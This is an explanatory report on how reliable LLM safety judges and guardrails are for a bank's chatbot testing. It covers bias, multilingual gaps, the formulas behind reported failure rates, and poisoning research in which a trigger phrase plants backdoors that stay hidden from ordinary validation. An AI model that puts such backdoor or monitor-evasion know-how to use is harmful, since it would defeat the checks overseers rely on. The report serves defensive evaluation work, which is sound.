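Another experiment seems to contradict this one. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had judges assess records of AI agents at work, first under a strict policy and then under a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe, as they should. The judges were recent models: GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol.

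The two policies covered the same risks and differed only in how much risk they tolerated, whereas Alloula and colleagues changed which content counted as harmful. A judge may be able to adjust its threshold without accepting a new definition of harm. Weng and colleagues also deliberately chose many ambiguous cases, where verdicts are easier to change. They counted the direction of the changes, not whether the new verdicts were correct.

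The researchers also reworded the policy, and three people checked that each version kept the original meaning. Moving the exceptions into a section at the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, beyond the changes seen when rerunning the same test. Restructuring the sentences changed 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts, again beyond the changes seen on a rerun. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such effect, which suggests that stronger models may give more consistent verdicts when a policy is reworded, although it is only one model.

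Adding version numbers and review notes to the policy changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly towards "unsafe". The 10.5% was for GPT-5.4-mini, which changed 6.8% of its verdicts when rerun on identical input, so only part of the 10.5% comes from the additions. A compliance department that reformats its policy should still run the judge again on answers it has already marked.

#### What this means for a bank's policy

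The bank's ban on tailored advice is probably more familiar to the judge than a ban on ball sports, but less familiar than one on self-harm or violent content. Models do have defaults for judging financial advice. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, labelled most advice in regulated fields unsafe when it had no detailed policy to apply. If it still did so when given the bank's policy, it might flag general information about savings products, which the bank permits. A more lenient judge might pass the recommendation of the cautious fund because the chatbot sounded careful and added a disclaimer.

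In either case, the bank would be measuring its chatbot against a definition of harm that came with the model. A supplier's accuracy figures are unlikely to reveal this, because most test sets use definitions close to the ones models learn in training.

The bank can test for this problem by running the judge on the same answers with its policy, without it, and with a version that allows tailored advice. If the fund recommendation gets a positive verdict all three times, the policy is not determining the verdict. The most useful test cases are those where the bank is stricter or more lenient than a typical AI company, because agreement on other cases is weak evidence that the judge is applying the bank's policy.

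Judges also differ in how much they adapt to a new policy. GPT-5.2 was consistently among those that adapted most and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among those that adapted least. Adaptability was not related to accuracy under the standard policy, so the judge at the top of a general ranking may be a bad choice for a company with its own rules. Alloula and colleagues advise such companies to prioritise judges that adapt.

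Judges were better at using new facts than new definitions. When the researchers gave them explanations of recent slang and events they were unlikely to recognise, the average score on those requests rose by about 10%, and unrelated explanations did little harm. A bank could usefully give its judge the names of new scams or a list of its newly launched products.

### Does a judge go easy on its relatives?

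The bank may buy its chatbot and its judge from the same company. Judges tend to prefer text that they or related models wrote. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a conflict of interest when a model family grades the safety of its own versions. In a red-team run, this preference would produce false negatives.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether precise yes-or-no criteria stop judges from favouring their own answers. They used 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three sets of criteria. Software could check two of the sets, which covered such things as whether a text contains no commas or whether a program passes a given test. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. They divided the rate for the judge's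 own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers, so 1 means no preference and 1.5 means that the judge overlooks its own failures 50% more often than those of unrelated models.

On the programming tests, most judges scored clearly above 1, and GPT-5 scored about 20. GPT-5 judged 97% of all the programming criteria correctly, but its few mistakes were heavily concentrated on its own programs. It may have made the same error about a problem when writing the program and when marking it, so the score doesn't show that GPT-5 recognised its own work. On simple instructions about the form of a text, nearly all the judges scored above 1, but the result was statistically significant for only two.

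The third set, HealthBench, has criteria that people wrote for medical chatbots. It has no objectively correct verdicts, so the researchers used a majority vote of five judges as the reference. Self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points, while some judges, including both Llama 4 models, gave themselves scores that were too low. The bias was stronger for criteria that describe something an answer should not do. Most safety rules, including the bank's, take this form.

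Self-preference was considerably worse when a judge chose between two answers than when it checked criteria one at a time. Taking a majority vote of judges from several model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

#### Measuring the preference properly

A judge may give its own model family the highest scores because that family's answers are the best. Awuni and colleagues encountered this problem with their four open models. Their Qwen judge appeared strongly biased towards Qwen's answers, but the other judges also scored those answers highly. The Yi judge appeared unbiased because Yi's answers were weak and the judge's inflated scores only raised them to average.

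The researchers therefore kept the answers the same and changed the judge. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available support, while the other three judges gave them 42.1%. Measured this way, all four judges favoured other models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, even though none of them was judging its own answers.

Familiarity may explain part of this preference. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to it, with an average probability per token about twice that of other text. Controlling for this predictability shrank the family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, and some models may share habits because they share training data.

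This experiment concerns the quality of ordinary answers and uses 2024 models. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports similar results for GPT and Claude judges from about the same time. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a newer safety test, used a panel of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to grade chatbots' answers to prompts about risks to children, so no judge was the only one grading models from its own family.

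The bank can use the method from Awuni and colleagues by having a judge from another model family mark the same stored answers and sending the disagreements to a qualified person. If, in those disagreements, the judge from the chatbot's own family keeps passing answers that the person calls harmful, the bank has a reason to replace that judge.

### Other languages

Most tests of judges are in English, and a judge that works well in English may do badly in other languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore, in which government institutes from several countries gave AI models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. The LLM judges' judgements differed materially from those of human experts in several of the languages, with the largest gaps in Japanese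 and Telugu.

*IndicSafe* (2026) reports a better result from a test of safety in South Asian languages. Bilingual people labelled 3,000 answers, and GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with theirs at a kappa of about 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of the disagreements concerned borderline cases.

A judge's accuracy in one language is weak evidence of its accuracy in another. Alloula and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate of their judges in Korean but only seventh in Japanese. Doing well on general knowledge tests in a language didn't guarantee good safety verdicts in it. Even within one language, there may be no best judge. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared seven judges on Chinese answers to disguised requests, and none was best at both catching harm and avoiding false alarms.

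Judges can also mark the same content differently in different languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested five judges on parallel material in 25 languages. Agreement across the languages averaged a kappa of only about 0.3, and was lower still for languages with little training text, according to Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*.

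Translating the judge's instructions into the language of the text is not a reliable remedy. Mehrabi and colleagues had four open judges mark texts, mostly written by people, on a five-point scale in 27 languages. Translating the instructions raised Gemma 3's average mark by 0.83 and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. The largest drop for a single language was 2.16 points, in Yoruba. Averaging over the judges would have hidden most of this, since the effects went in opposite directions. Both multilingual studies measured general quality and relied mainly on models from 2024 and early 2025, so they show that the language can matter, but not how much it affects a current safety judge.

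Sometimes the judge gives no verdict. *AfriGuard* (2026) tested several LLMs as judges of refusals in African languages, and up to 70% of the judgments on unsafe prompts failed or were blocked, apparently because of the models' own safety rules. If the software records a missing verdict as a pass, harmful answers are counted as safe. If it drops the record, the failure rate covers only the answers that the judge did assess. A report on a multilingual test should therefore state how many verdicts are missing in each language.

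*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out that companies are most tempted to use an LLM judge where qualified reviewers are scarce, which is also where such judges are least consistent and hardest to check.

### Dialects

Unequal treatment of dialects is an older problem in content moderation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, recounts a 2019 study in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. The classifiers had learned this bias from human labels. When the researchers told people the likely dialect of a tweet, they were less likely to call it offensive. A calibration set can carry the same bias if its labellers don't know the dialect, and the judge's error rate would then look lower than it is.

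Newer systems have some of the same problems. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) examined reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The models' agreement with human preferences was about 4% lower on average for African American Language than for mainstream English, and they often gave text in the dialect lower scores. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators on five varieties of English. One filter flagged too many harmless prompts in African American English, and another missed harmful ones.

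These studies cover reward models and image filters, so it is unclear how far LLM judges of chatbot answers share the problem. A bank could test this by asking speakers of a dialect to rewrite some of its stored customer messages without changing what the customer asks, then running the judge on both versions with the same chatbot answer. The test matters most where the judge is also the live guardrail, because it could then block answers to customers because they write in dialect.

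## Could the judge's training data be poisoned or contaminated?

A judge learns biases, such as favouring apologies, from its training data, which the buyer has usually never seen. People use "contaminated data" to mean at least four different problems, and a check that finds one may miss the others.

| Problem | What went wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Somebody planted corrupted examples on purpose | Wrong verdicts where the attacker wants them, normal verdicts elsewhere |
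| Label errors | People or models marked training examples wrongly, or under a different policy | Lower accuracy, or a mistaken rule that the judge applies consistently |
| Test leakage | Test items also appeared in the training data | A test score that may be too high, though the verdicts are no worse |
| Preference leakage | The judge and the target learned from each other's text or labels, or from a close relative's | Lenient verdicts on that target |

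Of the four problems, only poisoning requires an attacker. Researchers have found signs of the other three in widely used datasets and rankings, but the evidence on poisoning comes from laboratory experiments.

### How much poisoned data does it take?

*BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that corrupting a small share of the training data can make LLM judges and guardrail classifiers give wrong verdicts. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how much corrupted data an attacker needs, but did not test judges. The study involved training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

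A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

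Another experiment by the same team is closer to a judge's work, since gibberish is of little use to somebody who wants a harmful answer to pass. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to refuse harmful requests unless a certain phrase was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

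Developers often make specialised judges by fine-tuning a general model in this way, so the basic finding probably applies to them. The figure of 250 may not, because it comes from one simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more examples. They also didn't test whether a planted behaviour survives the safety training that commercial models go through, though in one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the planted behaviour. Neither study reports a real case of a poisoned judge.

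Poisoning would be hard to rule out by reading the data. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training sets written by other models are usually too large to check in full, and that a compromised model can pass hidden faults on to the models that learn from it.

Ordinary validation is unlikely to find such a fault either. In the fine-tuning experiment, the poisoned model behaved normally whenever the phrase was absent. Suppose the bank's judge passes any answer that contains one odd phrase, and the phrase occurs in one answer in 100,000. A calibration set of 1,000 answers has about a 1% chance of including it. If the set doesn't include it, the true positive rate, false positive rate and precision all look like those of a sound judge. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the poisoned judge gives the same verdicts each time.

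### When are label errors serious?

Random label errors do little damage. Na flipped training labels at random for a guardrail with 395 million parameters, and each additional 10% of flipped labels lowered its F1 score by only about 0.8 points. With 30% flipped, it still scored 80.56. Random errors push the model in both directions and largely cancel out, while poisoned examples all push it in the same direction.

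Accidental errors can also be systematic. *RM-R1* (2025) describes a fault in Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a collection of paired answers used to train models to prefer the better one. In about 30% of the collection, the rejected answers consistently contained a stray formatting code that the accepted answers lacked. A model could therefore learn to identify the rejected answer by the code alone. The affected part was mostly about mathematics and programming, so the fault's effect on safety verdicts is unclear.

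Many apparent errors are disagreements about policy. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, labels a question and its answer together, so a harmful question followed by a refusal counts as safe. Many other datasets would label the question itself as unsafe. A developer who merges these datasets without relabelling them teaches the judge two contradictory rules. Even under BeaverTails' definition, the human labellers agreed on only 81.68% of the safety labels. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabelled parts of nine datasets before combining them, and people decided the cases on which three models disagreed.

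Wrong labels in a test set can make a good judge look bad, but suppliers can also blame the labels for their judge's own mistakes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, reviews 1,420 cases in which the company's guardrail disagreed with the labels in public tests. The company decided that the label was wrong in 731 of them. After these corrections, the false negative rate of the guardrail's smaller version fell from 9.5% to 3.1%. Some of the corrections are hard to dispute, since one test had labelled "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful. But the company applied its own policy and reviewed only the disagreements. Any case where the guardrail and the label were both wrong still counted as a success, so the review could only improve the score.

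*ATBench* (2026) is a test set of 1,000 records of AI agents at work. Five of its researchers checked every label before release. They changed only five of the safe-or-unsafe labels, but 165 of the labels for the source, type or consequences of a failure. A buyer whose dashboard sorts failures by category should therefore ask separately how accurate the category labels are.

### Who labelled the training data?

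A judge's training labels often come from other LLMs. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, used GPT-4 to label much of the training data for their guardrail and had people check 500 items. GPT-4 agreed with the people on 92% of items about whether the prompt was harmful, 95% about whether the model had refused, and 82% about whether the answer was harmful, which is the question a red-team judge has to answer. Some of the disagreements on that question were probably close calls, because people labelling a related test set agreed only moderately with each other on it.

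LLM labels can still produce a good judge. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes classifiers that were trained on the combined labels of several LLMs and matched classifiers trained on human labels. It also warns that models may not readily write some kinds of harmful text, which leaves gaps in the examples they produce.

Records of who made the labels can get lost when other developers reuse the data. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail trained on WildGuard's data and calls the labels "human-annotated", although GPT-4 and another automatic tool produced many of them. The guardrail's developers then used GPT-4.1 to add labels for the type of harm. A buyer who read only *GLiGuard* would think people made the original labels.

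The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard, a guardrail that Alibaba's Qwen team fine-tuned from Qwen3 on 1.19 million examples. Qwen models wrote some of the answers in those examples, several Qwen models voted on the labels for unlabelled examples, and another Qwen model helped to correct the labels. The voted safety labels scored above 0.9 on F1 against a human-labelled sample, so they were mostly right. But if a bank used Qwen3Guard to judge a Qwen chatbot, the judge and the chatbot could share mistakes that the voting models also made.

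IBM used more outside labels for *Granite Guardian* (2024). It had people at an outside company label 7,000 pairs of prompts and answers, and measured how often the labellers agreed. It then used early versions of its own guardrail to label more data, so the human labels still cover only part of the training set.

### Preference leakage

Preference leakage is an extension of self-preference in which a judge favors models that learned from its text, even if they have a different name and supplier. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained one copy of the small model Mistral 7B on GPT-4o's answers and another on Gemini's. GPT-4o and Gemini then judged which copy gave better answers to new questions.

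The preference leakage score compares how often the two judges choose each copy. It is 0 if both judges choose each copy at the same rate, and 20% if each judge prefers the copy trained on its own answers in 60% of comparisons. The researchers then tried judges less closely related to the models that wrote the training answers.

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Preference leakage score |
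|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The effect doesn't always appear. The score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and only 5.2% when the small models learned from GPT-4o's and Gemini's choices between answers instead of from their text. This suggests that most of the leakage comes through copied style. Removing stylistic features from the answers also reduced the score for the pairs that had shown the most leakage.

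Asking the judge whether it is biased would not reveal the problem, because judges were only about as accurate as guessing at recognising text from models they had trained. In a separate test with human labels, warning the judge in its instructions did not help. Adjusting its scores using a separate set of examples more than halved the bias.

These experiments measured preferences between ordinary answers, used 2024 models, and tested only targets that had learned from the judge. They don't show how much a safety judge would favour related models, or what happens when the judge has learned from the target, as would be the case if Qwen3Guard graded a Qwen chatbot. Still, leakage was worse on subjective questions, and whether a remark about "somebody seven years from retirement" counts as tailored advice is fairly subjective.

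### Has the judge already seen the test?

A judge can score well on a public test because its training data included the test items. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) compared the prompts in its training collection with those in RewardBench, a common test for models that score answers, and looked for shared runs of more than seven words. It found matches for 673 of the test prompts, and two other popular training collections matched 800 and 381.

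According to *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, a researcher's blog post, the overlap between Skywork's training data and the RewardBench test prompts was found after Skywork had topped the RewardBench ranking. Nobody seems to have copied the prompts on purpose. The RewardBench team suspected that a Llama model had seen them in its own training and repeated them when the source of Skywork's data used the model to write new examples.

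Overlap with the test data doesn't prove that a model's score is too high. When the Skywork team removed most of the overlapping examples and retrained its two models, their overall scores rose by about half a point. The researchers think the removed examples may have taught preferences that differed from those in the test. The "decontaminated" collection still had matches for 460 test prompts.

Most guardrails' training data isn't public, so researchers check for contamination by comparing scores on public and new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compares ten guardrails this way. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones, while one version of Granite Guardian fell by only 6.5 points. Leakage is a plausible explanation, but there were only 145 new prompts, and about half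 of them presented harmful requests as business or research tasks, which may have made the new set harder.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop, from an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data to 0.000 on 200 JailbreakBench prompts, which it treats as unseen. But Young counts JailbreakBench among the public tests. Whether a test is new to a judge depends on when and how the developer trained the judge. Eiras and colleagues note that several judges they tested were released after JailbreakBench's dataset for comparing judges, and may have been trained on it or on similar data.

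Translated or slightly edited test items can leak into training data, so removing exact copies isn't enough. Astroware AI kept each prompt, its harmless counterpart and all its translations together in either the training set or the test set. WildGuard's test items come from the same process that produced much of its training data, so even with no copied items, a high score on them is weaker evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar text. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that leakage can't be undone once a model has trained on the test, so its developers keep their test items private.

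### What can a buyer verify?

Anyone can download the weights of an open model, which are the numbers that make up the model. A closed model runs only on the supplier's servers. A buyer can check more with an open model, but often cannot check the training data. In 2024, Rao and colleagues compared 11 moderation tools, of which nine had public weights and only three had public training data.

| Check | Open model | Closed model | What it leaves uncertain |
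|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Search the data, if the developer published it | Ask the supplier for a description | Whether a large dataset contains a few corrupted examples |
| Labelling records | Have people relabel a sample, if the data is public | Ask who or what made the labels, and how often people agreed | Whether the labels fit the bank's policy |
| File signature | Confirm that the file is the one the developer released | None, since the buyer has no file | Whether the developer's own data was sound |
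| Private test items | Run them on the bank's own machines | Send them under a contract that bars their use in training | Rare hidden triggers |
| Second judge | Compare verdicts | Compare verdicts | Mistakes that both judges share |

Public data makes faults easier to find. Outsiders discovered the stray code and the overlap with RewardBench because they could search Skywork's collection. Similar faults in a private dataset would probably stay hidden, so a closed model with no known data problems isn't necessarily cleaner. Its buyer depends on what the supplier chooses to disclose or is legally required to. A useful disclosure would trace each example to its source. Astroware AI says it records the policy category, source, language and generation method for each example.

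A file signature is a cryptographic check that shows whether a file has changed since the developer signed it. It protects against somebody replacing the judge with a tampered copy, but a judge trained on poisoned data can still have a valid signature.

Private test items are the best protection against leaked tests, and they also catch faults that affect many answers. If a mistaken rule affects 5% of the bank's answers, a sample of 1,000 answers will contain about 50 affected ones. The bank should write new items periodically, because the supplier of a hosted judge receives every item the bank sends.

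Running a second judge on every stored answer is more likely to expose a rare trigger than checking any sample, because a judge with separate training probably won't react to the same phrase. But a different supplier doesn't guarantee separate training. WildGuard's data also went into *GLiGuard* and the Skywork collection, and *RM-R1* used part of that collection. HaloGuard comes from a US company, but its base model is Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The bank should therefore ask both suppliers which base model they started from and which models wrote or labelled their training data.

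## How often is the judge wrong, and what does that do to the reported failure rate?

In one published test of LLM judges, the best judge agreed with a human labeller almost every time, while in another, four judges did little better than chance. Much of this difference comes from the outputs the judges had to mark, so a supplier can truthfully quote a flattering figure.

The reported failure rate can also be inaccurate when the judge's error rate is low. If harmful answers are rare, even a good judge can raise more false alarms than correct ones. A bank can estimate the true failure rate from the reported one by inverting a simple formula.

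### Basic checks

The favourable result comes from *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026), which tested 37 general-purpose models on basic checks of quality and security, using five styles of instructions. The 534 test items fell into eight groups, six of which covered unwanted output such as personal data, help with breaking the law, or remarks that could damage a brand. About half of the items were positive.

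GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 0.96 when prompted to reason step by step. Several open models with at least 32 billion parameters also agreed well with the labels. Across five runs at temperature zero, agreement between runs was at least 95.5% for each of the 12 best models.

One person labelled all the items, so the scores measure agreement with that person. The researchers also chose the 12 finalists using a sample of the same items, which probably inflates the winner's score slightly. Only 34 items were jailbreak attempts, and some of the smaller finalists, when given step-by-step instructions, returned a correctly formatted verdict on 74% to 85% of them.

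Biskupski and Kleber tested five models built for judging or filtering, and on average all five scored below a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters. ShieldGemma did about as well as guessing. Granite Guardian did well on most of the topics it was built for, but specialised models adapt poorly to a new policy, and the four filters among the five don't explain their verdicts. Asking general-purpose judges to review their own first verdicts made nearly all of them worse.

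### Answers that had already fooled a judge

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four specialised judges on the results of attacks: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, using five methods that ranged from simply asking to automated attacks. A fifth judge, StrongREJECT, scored the answers, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged.

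The labellers rated each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. An answer that tried to comply counted even if its instructions would not have worked. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired people to label the rest. They checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of them.

By these labels, 1,437 answers were harmful and 5,205 were harmless. The text reports 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total, so the percentages seem to be swapped. The counts are probably right, since the researchers also say that there were fewer answers at each higher level of harm. If so, nearly four in five of the StrongREJECT flags in this collection were false alarms.

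The researchers compared the four judges on a subset of 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption. The HarmBench classifier scored 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% on a larger Gemma model's.

Changing the threshold would not have solved this. On Llama's answers, JailJudge scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Chance would be 50%.

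These results come from unusually hard cases. A judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless answer in the collection, and judges tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose two judges each wrongly flag 50 of 1,000 harmless answers, and they share 30 of those mistakes. The second judge's false positive rate is 5% on all the harmless answers, but 60% on the 50 that the first judge flagged. A bank that sent every chatbot answer to one of the four judges should therefore expect much better than 57%.

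The study also provides little evidence about missed harm. Nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT had passed, because nearly all of them would have been refusals or irrelevant text and the budget was limited. Any harmful answers among them are missing from the results. The four judges are older, specialised models, so the results may not hold for a current general-purpose judge.

The judges' accuracy depended heavily on the request. Keeping only the 41 requests they judged most accurately raised average accuracy to 70%. The researchers offer these requests as a more reliable benchmark, but they chose them using the judges' accuracy on the same data. Dropping difficult requests also makes a test easier to score, but the harms it leaves out are just as important.

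### Seven judges on the same answers

The Chinese benchmark from Yang and colleagues includes answers that judges passed, so it can show harm the judges missed. Four recent models each answered 8,877 disguised requests, and about 20% of the answers were harmful according to the reference labels. The table shows how seven judges did. The last column is the failure rate each judge would have reported, calculated from the published figures.

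| Judge | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 43% | 8% | 82% | 15% |
| MD-Judge | 47% | 8% | 83% | 16% |
| NemoGuard | 26% | 6% | 81% | 10% |
| PolyGuard | 43% | 69% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as safe | 45% | 7% | 84% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as harmful | 60% | 15% | 80% | 24% |
| WildGuard | 23% | 3% | 82% | 7% |
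| YuFeng-XGuard | 64% | 12% | 83% | 23% |

Depending on the judge, a compliance officer could have received any failure rate from 7% to 64% for the same answers. The rates for CART also varied widely, but each judge there also steered the search, whereas here only the judge changes.

Accuracy is almost useless for choosing between these judges because 80% of the answers are harmless. A program that labelled every answer harmless would be 80% accurate. WildGuard is 82% accurate, although it misses more than three-quarters of the harmful answers.

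A judge's total can be nearly correct even when many of its verdicts are wrong. YuFeng-XGuard's 23% is close to the true 20%, but it misses more than a third of the harmful answers, and 44% of its flags are wrong, so the two kinds of error mostly cancel out. If the bank's developers worked through the flagged answers, they would spend almost half their time on harmless ones.

Qwen3Guard can label an answer "disputed", and whoever writes the software decides whether that counts as a failure. Counting it as one raises the reported failure rate from 15% to 24%, so this setting matters as much as the choice between some of the judges. NemoGuard returned 625 outputs that the researchers couldn't turn into a verdict, and they left these out of its figures.

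Most of the reference labels came from LLMs. Three models voted, and a fourth reviewed the cases where they disagreed. Three experts then checked between 20% and 80% of the answers, checking a larger share where the models had disagreed more. The table therefore mostly shows how well small specialised judges agree with larger models.

Some of the "misses" also look like policy differences. In one case, the target model translated a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and says that talk of its dangers only causes panic. The reference label is "unsafe" because the translation repeats the message without correcting it. YuFeng-XGuard labeled it safe, as many people would.

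On plain requests, the judges' disagreement with the reference labels was below 8% for most combinations of judge and topic. On disguised requests, it was between 14% and 24% for every judge except PolyGuard. This rise is weak evidence that the disguises confused the judges, because the share of harmful answers also rose, from under 2% to 20%. Even a judge that passed everything would have disagreed with the labels more often on disguised requests. The results for two disguises that scatter the harmful words across the layout of an answer are better evidence, because no judge caught more than 27% of the harmful answers in either case.

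### From errors to a reported rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula that connects a judge's errors to the rate it reports. Let α be the true failure rate, meaning the share of outputs that are really harmful. The judge flags some of these correctly and some of the harmless ones by mistake, so on average

**reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)**

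where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. For WildGuard, the first part is 23% of 20%, or 4.6%, and the second is 3.1% of 80%, or 2.5%. Together they make the 7% in the table.

Suppose the bank has a judge review 10,000 answers that its guardrail let through, and that 1% of them are harmful. The judge is good, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

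- Of the 100 harmful answers, it flags 90 and misses 10.
- Of the 9,900 harmless answers, it wrongly flags 495.
- It therefore flags 585 answers in total, and only 90 of these flags (15%) are correct.

The dashboard would show a failure rate of 5.85%, nearly six times the true one, because harmless answers so heavily outnumber harmful ones.

The same judge would do well in a test with more harm in it:

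| True failure rate | Reported rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 90% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |
| 80% | 73.0% | 99% |

This judge overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below a third and understates it when the true rate is above a third. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the judge's errors cancel out when the true rate equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive and false negative rates, here 5% ÷ (5% + 10%). The true rate may be above a third in a red-team run on a weak target, but it is almost certainly below a third in a review of ordinary customer chats.

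The favourable study is less reassuring when harmful answers are rare. A judge with a true positive rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 4% would score an F1 of 0.96 on a balanced test. If only 1% of the bank's answers were harmful, the same judge's F1 would fall to 0.32, and about four in five of its flags would be wrong.

Judge errors also hide progress. If the bank improved its guardrail and cut the true failure rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate would go from 6.7% to 5.85%. A manager might conclude that the work had achieved little, even though it had halved the number of harmful answers.

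### Equal accuracy, unequal scores

A judge's errors can affect the reported failure rates of two systems differently, even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give a harmful answer half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The reported failure rate is 46% for system A and 60% for system B.

The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. These error rates follow from the figures in the example:

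| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more harmful outputs than it wrongly flags on system A and does the reverse on system B, so the reported failure rate is too low for A and too high for B. A bank that compared two suppliers this way would choose A because of the judge's errors. Larger samples would make the bank more confident in that choice without correcting the errors.

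Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. A judge's error rate can also differ between two attacks on the same target, if one of them tends to produce the garbled or invented answers that judges wrongly flag. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each target and attack method, which they say researchers rarely do.

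The requests can also distort the failure rate. In a large comparison of jailbreak methods, Chouldechova and colleagues found requests labelled harmful that asked for tips on using adult dating apps or how adult website subscriptions work. Answering these would not violate any reasonable reading of the suppliers' policies. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, was borderline in seven, and was clearly allowed in two. A target that answers such requests gets a high failure rate even if the judge correctly records that it complied.

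### One success in 392 tries

Many testers count a test goal as a success if any attempt at it works, so making more attempts can greatly raise the success rate. If a target gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an established one. The new method tried 49 combinations of settings eight times each, for a total of 392 answers per request, and then used a scoring model to pick the most promising. The established method produced only one answer per request. The two rates therefore measure different things and can't show which method is better.

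Chouldechova and colleagues then ran a similar experiment of their own. With one try per request, about 20% of requests succeeded under nearly all the settings. With 49 tries, more requests succeeded under settings that made the output more random. In another test, they sent harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each without a jailbreak, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

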